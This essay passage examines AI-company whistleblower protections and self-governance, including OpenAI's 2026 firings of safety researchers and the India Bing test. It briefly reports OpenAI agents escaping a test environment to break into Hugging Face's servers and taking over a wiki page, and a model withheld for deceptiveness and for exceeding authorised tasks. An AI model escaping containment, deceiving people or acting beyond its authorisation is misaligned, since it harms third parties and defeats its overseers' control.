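Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by mid-September 2026. AIP's legislative tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025), lists introduction as the only action on both the Senate and House versions. In June 2026 two of the sponsors offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of reaching a vote. POGO (2026), a government watchdog, reported in September that the Senate had failed, by a vote of 50 to 46, to bring its version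 of the defence bill to the floor. Senators could still negotiate with the House from their committee's text, but the negotiators would then probably have to add the amendment themselves.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already protects staff who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about dangers. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, the danger has to be catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Kokotajlo, whose work was forecasting, might not have qualified.

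"Illusion" seems too strong, however, because ordinary whistleblower protection grows whenever a legislature turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. SB 53 also requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and protects covered staff who report a violation. If the engineer's company had promised the test in its framework, skipping it could now be illegal in California. An engineer outside the protected group could then use the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking.

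The European Union has moved in the same direction. Its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. The directive sets an order of steps much like the fourth principle's. People can go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if the public faces an imminent danger. But the directive protects reports of legal breaches, and it may offer little to an engineer working in San Francisco.

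### The firings of 2026

OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 tested the demand for open criticism. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues see her firing as part of a pattern, but concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation.

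On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had let METR examine its internal records of the hack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

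The three gave their account a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still working out its policies. They said Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni had been working with people outside the company on preserving the ability to monitor what AI models are doing. Board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang could read an executive's email because OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. They wrote that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

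OpenAI gives a different account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes its first statement, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI said in a public statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also shared with NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made.

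OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot check its account. Its statements also leave some doubt about METR's role. Forlini wrote that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR, but Huo reported that the company said the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of it. Korbak said that the company gave him no other reason, and gave that one only verbally.

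Still, the three have an obvious interest in their version, and a company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who works on safety. Wang's case depends on who knew what about an email account. The case for Korbak and Balesni is stronger if their description of the rules is accurate, since it is hard to blame people for breaking a rule that the company had not yet set. The federal bill might not have helped either of them, because METR is a private organisation and not on the list of protected recipients. Under the Right to Warn principles, staff should be able to approach independent bodies like METR.

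### Where the four demands stand

OpenAI has largely met the demand to stop using nondisparagement agreements, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. Anthropic had put such clauses in some severance agreements, but said in July 2024 that it was removing them and that former staff were free to raise safety concerns. These are company policies that later management could reverse.

The demand for anonymous reporting has been partly met. OpenAI has a hotline, and Anthropic had one by June 2024 for concerns about compliance with its own safety policy. SB 53 now requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal channel and to pass the reports to directors, while the EU's channel leads to a regulator. None of these is the single route the signatories described, which would be open to former staff and also lead to an independent expert organisation. Staff who use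 a company's own hotline must also trust the company not to trace them, which is why the signatories asked for the process to be "verifiably" anonymous.

The evidence on open criticism is mixed. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a call for slower development, including 394 from OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter. Staff had evidently become much more willing to pressure their employers, though the Hugging Face hack had also given them a new reason to do so. Three months later the firings gave them a reason to be careful, whatever OpenAI intended, because the company did not explain which conduct it considered unacceptable.

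The demand to protect staff who make confidential information public remains unmet in the United States. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, and the federal bill would not either. The EU comes closest to meeting the demand, but only for disclosures about breaches of EU law.

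## What the episode shows about AI companies governing themselves

Kokotajlo's complaint went beyond how OpenAI treated its staff, to the public's reliance on AI companies "to self-govern". Put together with what Hilton and the other signatories added, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Commercial pressure rewards companies for releasing models quickly.
2. Nobody outside a company can make it keep its safety promises.
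3. Outsiders usually cannot see whether it has broken them.
4. The company can silence the insiders who do see.
5. So nobody should rely on self-governance when the stakes are highest, because the pressure is then greatest and a broken promise does the most harm.

There is decent evidence for the early steps. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model before launch. But a company representative said in the Sun Journal that the testers had rehearsed beforehand and that OpenAI would have launched an earlier, already tested version if the results had been bad. In 2025, according to Storyboard18, eight people told reporters that testers had only a few days with newer models. That April OpenAI also wrote into its safety framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune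 (2025) reported. The clause has some logic, since a company that holds back alone may achieve little once a rival's model is out, but it allows the least careful company to set the standard for the others.

Enforcement was also internal. Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that under OpenAI's 2023 plan, executives make safety decisions and the board can reverse them. OpenAI published the plan a month after its staff had forced the previous board to take Altman back.

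The last step is the weakest, because a company may keep a promise that nobody can enforce if it cares about its reputation, fears lawsuits or employs people with consciences. The first four steps show that self-governance is not guaranteed to work, but finding out how often it fails requires looking at what companies do.

People have also drawn conclusions of very different strength from the episode. One is that OpenAI was untrustworthy in 2024, which requires evidence about OpenAI alone. A bolder one is that nobody can rely on any AI company to govern itself, which requires evidence that OpenAI's competitors face the same pressures. The boldest is that outside regulation would do better, which requires a comparison with real regulators. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes straight from the insiders' warning to urging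 readers to press Congress for regulation, a step the warning alone cannot support.

### How much a resignation proves

The money Kokotajlo expected to lose shows that he was sincere, but he could still have been mistaken. Someone as worried about an AI catastrophe as he was might have left almost any company that was trying to build AGI. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's managers might have been reckless or honestly believed that people were exaggerating the danger.

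An example with made-up numbers shows how much the size of the staff matters. Suppose a company has 30 safety employees, and an observer initially thinks it equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Each employee has a 10 per cent chance of resigning in protest if the company is untrustworthy, and a 2 per cent chance if it is trustworthy, since any large staff will include some pessimists.

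The public would have heard about any of the 30 employees who resigned, so the relevant probability is that at least one of them would. This is 96 per cent at an untrustworthy company (1 − 0.9³⁰) and 45 per cent at a trustworthy one (1 − 0.98³⁰). By Bayes' rule, hearing of a resignation raises the probability that the company is untrustworthy from 50 per cent to 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.45), or about 68 per cent. The probability would have risen to 83 per cent if the observer had picked Kokotajlo in advance and he had then resigned.

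The answer changes a good deal with the number of pessimists and the number of resignations:

| Chance that each employee of a trustworthy company resigns in protest | Probability that the company is untrustworthy if at least one resigns | The same if at least three resign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 68 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 55 per cent | 76 per cent |

The second row may be more realistic, because people who already worry about AI are the most likely to take safety jobs. The last column assumes that employees decide independently, but one resignation often prompts another, so a cluster of resignations is weaker evidence than these figures imply. A single resignation proves little by itself, and what the person reports after leaving can matter more.

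### Microsoft's test in India

Newton found the Right to Warn signatories' charges thin. He wrote in Platformer that he sympathised with people who warn of problems that have not happened yet, because journalists often do the same, but he thought the signatories had failed to connect their fears to their companies' products and decisions. He also wanted to know what safe development would look like in practice. Microsoft had denied the one specific charge, Kokotajlo's Bing story.

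According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, Microsoft reversed its denial later in June 2024, confirming to The New York Times that it had tested the early version of Bing in India without the joint safety board's approval. Kevin Roose, who had conducted the interview, wrote that "this kind of public walkback is very rare". Kokotajlo had the story second-hand, but he was right on the point that Microsoft disputed.

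Nobody could have learned of the unapproved test from Microsoft's earlier statements, which didn't mention it. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Microsoft also wrote, in a description of the safety board, that it had applied the board's review process to GPT-4. Both statements may well be true, since the tests did start with older models and Microsoft could have been referring to the review before GPT-4's public release.

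Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises a later Wall Street Journal report that an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the Journal's Keach Hagey, adds that in winter 2022 Altman told the board the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

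The New Yorker supported the India story again in April 2026, identifying the director as Tasha McCauley and quoting Hilton's recollection that OpenAI had "kind of completely ignored" the breach. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) dates Microsoft's confirmation to after the New Yorker article, but that cannot have been the first, because Mowshowitz was already discussing a confirmation by Microsoft in June 2024.

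The case fits the argument against self-governance well. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a safety board voluntarily, but Microsoft skipped its review of the test, and OpenAI apparently did not pursue the matter. An OpenAI director found out by chance. The public learned of it about a year and a half later, from a former employee who had refused to give up his right to criticise the company. OpenAI did not skip the review itself, however, and Madhyamam reports that it had advised against the test. Nobody has shown that the test did serious harm.

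### Safety staff and the computing power they were promised

Figures have emerged since June 2024 that bear on Kokotajlo's main claim, the missing pivot to safety research.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). He also said that management had no intention of giving his team the resources it had promised (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had publicly pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by 2023. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for profitable work,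 which the company disputes.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable. OpenAI promised a share of the hardware it had in 2023, and its total kept growing, so the same amount would have become a smaller share. But growth alone could explain the gap only if the total had increased at least tenfold before OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Leike recalled the promise as "a pretty effective retention tool". He complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who reportedly told him that the promise had never been realistic. If that is right, OpenAI was retaining safety researchers with a promise that a senior executive did not believe it could fulfill.

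*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo saying in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. Those who left included John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up", but he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Ilya Sutskever, Leike's co-lead, wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Some of those who stayed moved to other teams and continued similar work. Still, losing nearly half the group within months looks like more than ordinary turnover, particularly after the company had broken its promise to the group's central team.

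In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI and said that it was disbanding the AGI Readiness team, which he had led, and moving its staff to other teams. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned two years later and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because outsiders depend heavily on those safety reports to judge the company's models.

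### OpenAI's resistance to outside control

Kokotajlo once had more hope for self-governance. He told Goldman that the plan in 2022 was for companies to agree to voluntary commitments that could later serve as a "template for legislation and regulation". He therefore saw OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 as a kind of betrayal. He and William Saunders wrote in a letter that the company's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". Goldman reports that they sent the letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, but according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, they sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, who later vetoed the bill.

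Companies can have good reasons to oppose a bill. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li thought people were overhyping the threat from AI, and critics of SB 1047 feared it would stifle innovation. OpenAI's opposition to the bill is at most modest evidence of bad faith. But it does weaken one defence of self-governance, which is that companies will govern themselves only until legislation is in place.

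In April 2025 Kokotajlo was one of the former employees behind the brief in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. That month he also joined more than 30 people who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from restructuring (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The signatories argued that the attorneys general had power over OpenAI because a charity controlled it, and that the public would lose this protection if the charity lost control. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would become stronger and that the business would become a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

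OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the company, and all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, according to the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes. The overlap may help the foundation steer the business, but it also means that nearly all of the foundation's directors are checking their own decisions.

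Musk lost his case before a jury in May 2026 (The Information, 2026), a setback for former employees who had hoped the lawsuit would hold OpenAI to its founding promises. The jury ruled only on Musk's claims, so the verdict does not settle whether the company handles safety responsibly.

### When OpenAI held back a model

OpenAI's best answer to its critics came in September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November,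 OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

In 2024 Kokotajlo had the impression that OpenAI's safety protocols rarely slowed anything down. Here they stopped a major product during a race with competitors. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and OpenAI arguably had commercial reasons for it too, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. But a company that cared only about speed could have released the model and tried to fix it later, so the decision is real evidence against the charge that OpenAI is simply reckless.

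OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence for self-governance, because the company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and nobody outside could have stopped it from deciding differently. It also acted soon after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, when it was under unusual scrutiny. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company paused some training after that attack. Yet Kahn also describes evidence that a different group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

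That same month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, so he presumably does not think voluntary restraint is enough. His statement could be a sign of a healthy company, in which a senior scientist may publicly describe the dangers of its work. But it is easy to support rules before a legislature writes them, and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. The company's conduct towards a specific, demanding bill would be better evidence than a general appeal.

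### Whether the problem is OpenAI's alone

Anthropic is a natural comparison because Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded it, and Leike and Schulman later moved there. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. This is one resignation from a company with many worried employees, so by the earlier arithmetic it is weak evidence. Employees can evidently fear where AI is heading and still stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk.

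Newton saw a similar pattern at Meta and Google before it appeared at OpenAI. Companies hired idealistic people to build safeguards, then lost interest as commercial incentives took over. Some of those people spoke out, and the companies broke up their teams and announced that the work was now everyone's responsibility. These are selected examples, but they make it harder to blame everything on Altman. The pressures in the argument also apply to any company in the race. They justify refusing to rely on any one company's promises, a more cautious position than calling every company dishonest.

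The episode does not by itself show that regulation would work better. If the law had required a safety review before the India test, Microsoft would have risked a penalty for skipping it, but a regulator might still have known no more than OpenAI's board did. Companies also try to shape the rules that bind them. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz quotes a count of 35 in-house lobbyists at OpenAI, with 50 expected by the end of 2024. The best reason to expect regulation to do better is that, unlike self-governance, it can bind all the competitors at once, so that a careful company does not fall behind a careless one.

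### Whether safety researchers should leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, urged safety-minded staff to quit. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had described a reason to leave when he told Goldman that the majority's opinion and people's incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company, so it is not surprising when its staff conclude that winning the race would be good for humanity. He regretted not having left sooner. People who stay also risk lending their reputations to a company whose decisions they cannot change.

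One argument against resigning is that it removes the people who would object from inside the company. Someone had to run the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, for example, and take the results seriously. Kokotajlo did not tell everyone to leave, and in June 2024 he wrote that he hoped his former colleagues would keep pushing for transparency from the inside.

An episode from OpenAI's early years suggests that threatening to leave can be more useful than leaving. Executives discussed a plan to get world powers to compete to fund the company, and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting, according to the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser, recalled that Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says he was not serious about the plan. If Hedley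 is right, the employees had influence because they still worked there, though such a threat works only if people sometimes carry it out. The same kind of threat brought Altman back in November 2023, so employees' threats to quit improve safety only when enough of the staff want them to.

This influence may not last. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every day of human work, according to Kahn, and the company hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a researcher stays in order to object at the decisive moment, the company may by then not need researchers enough to listen.
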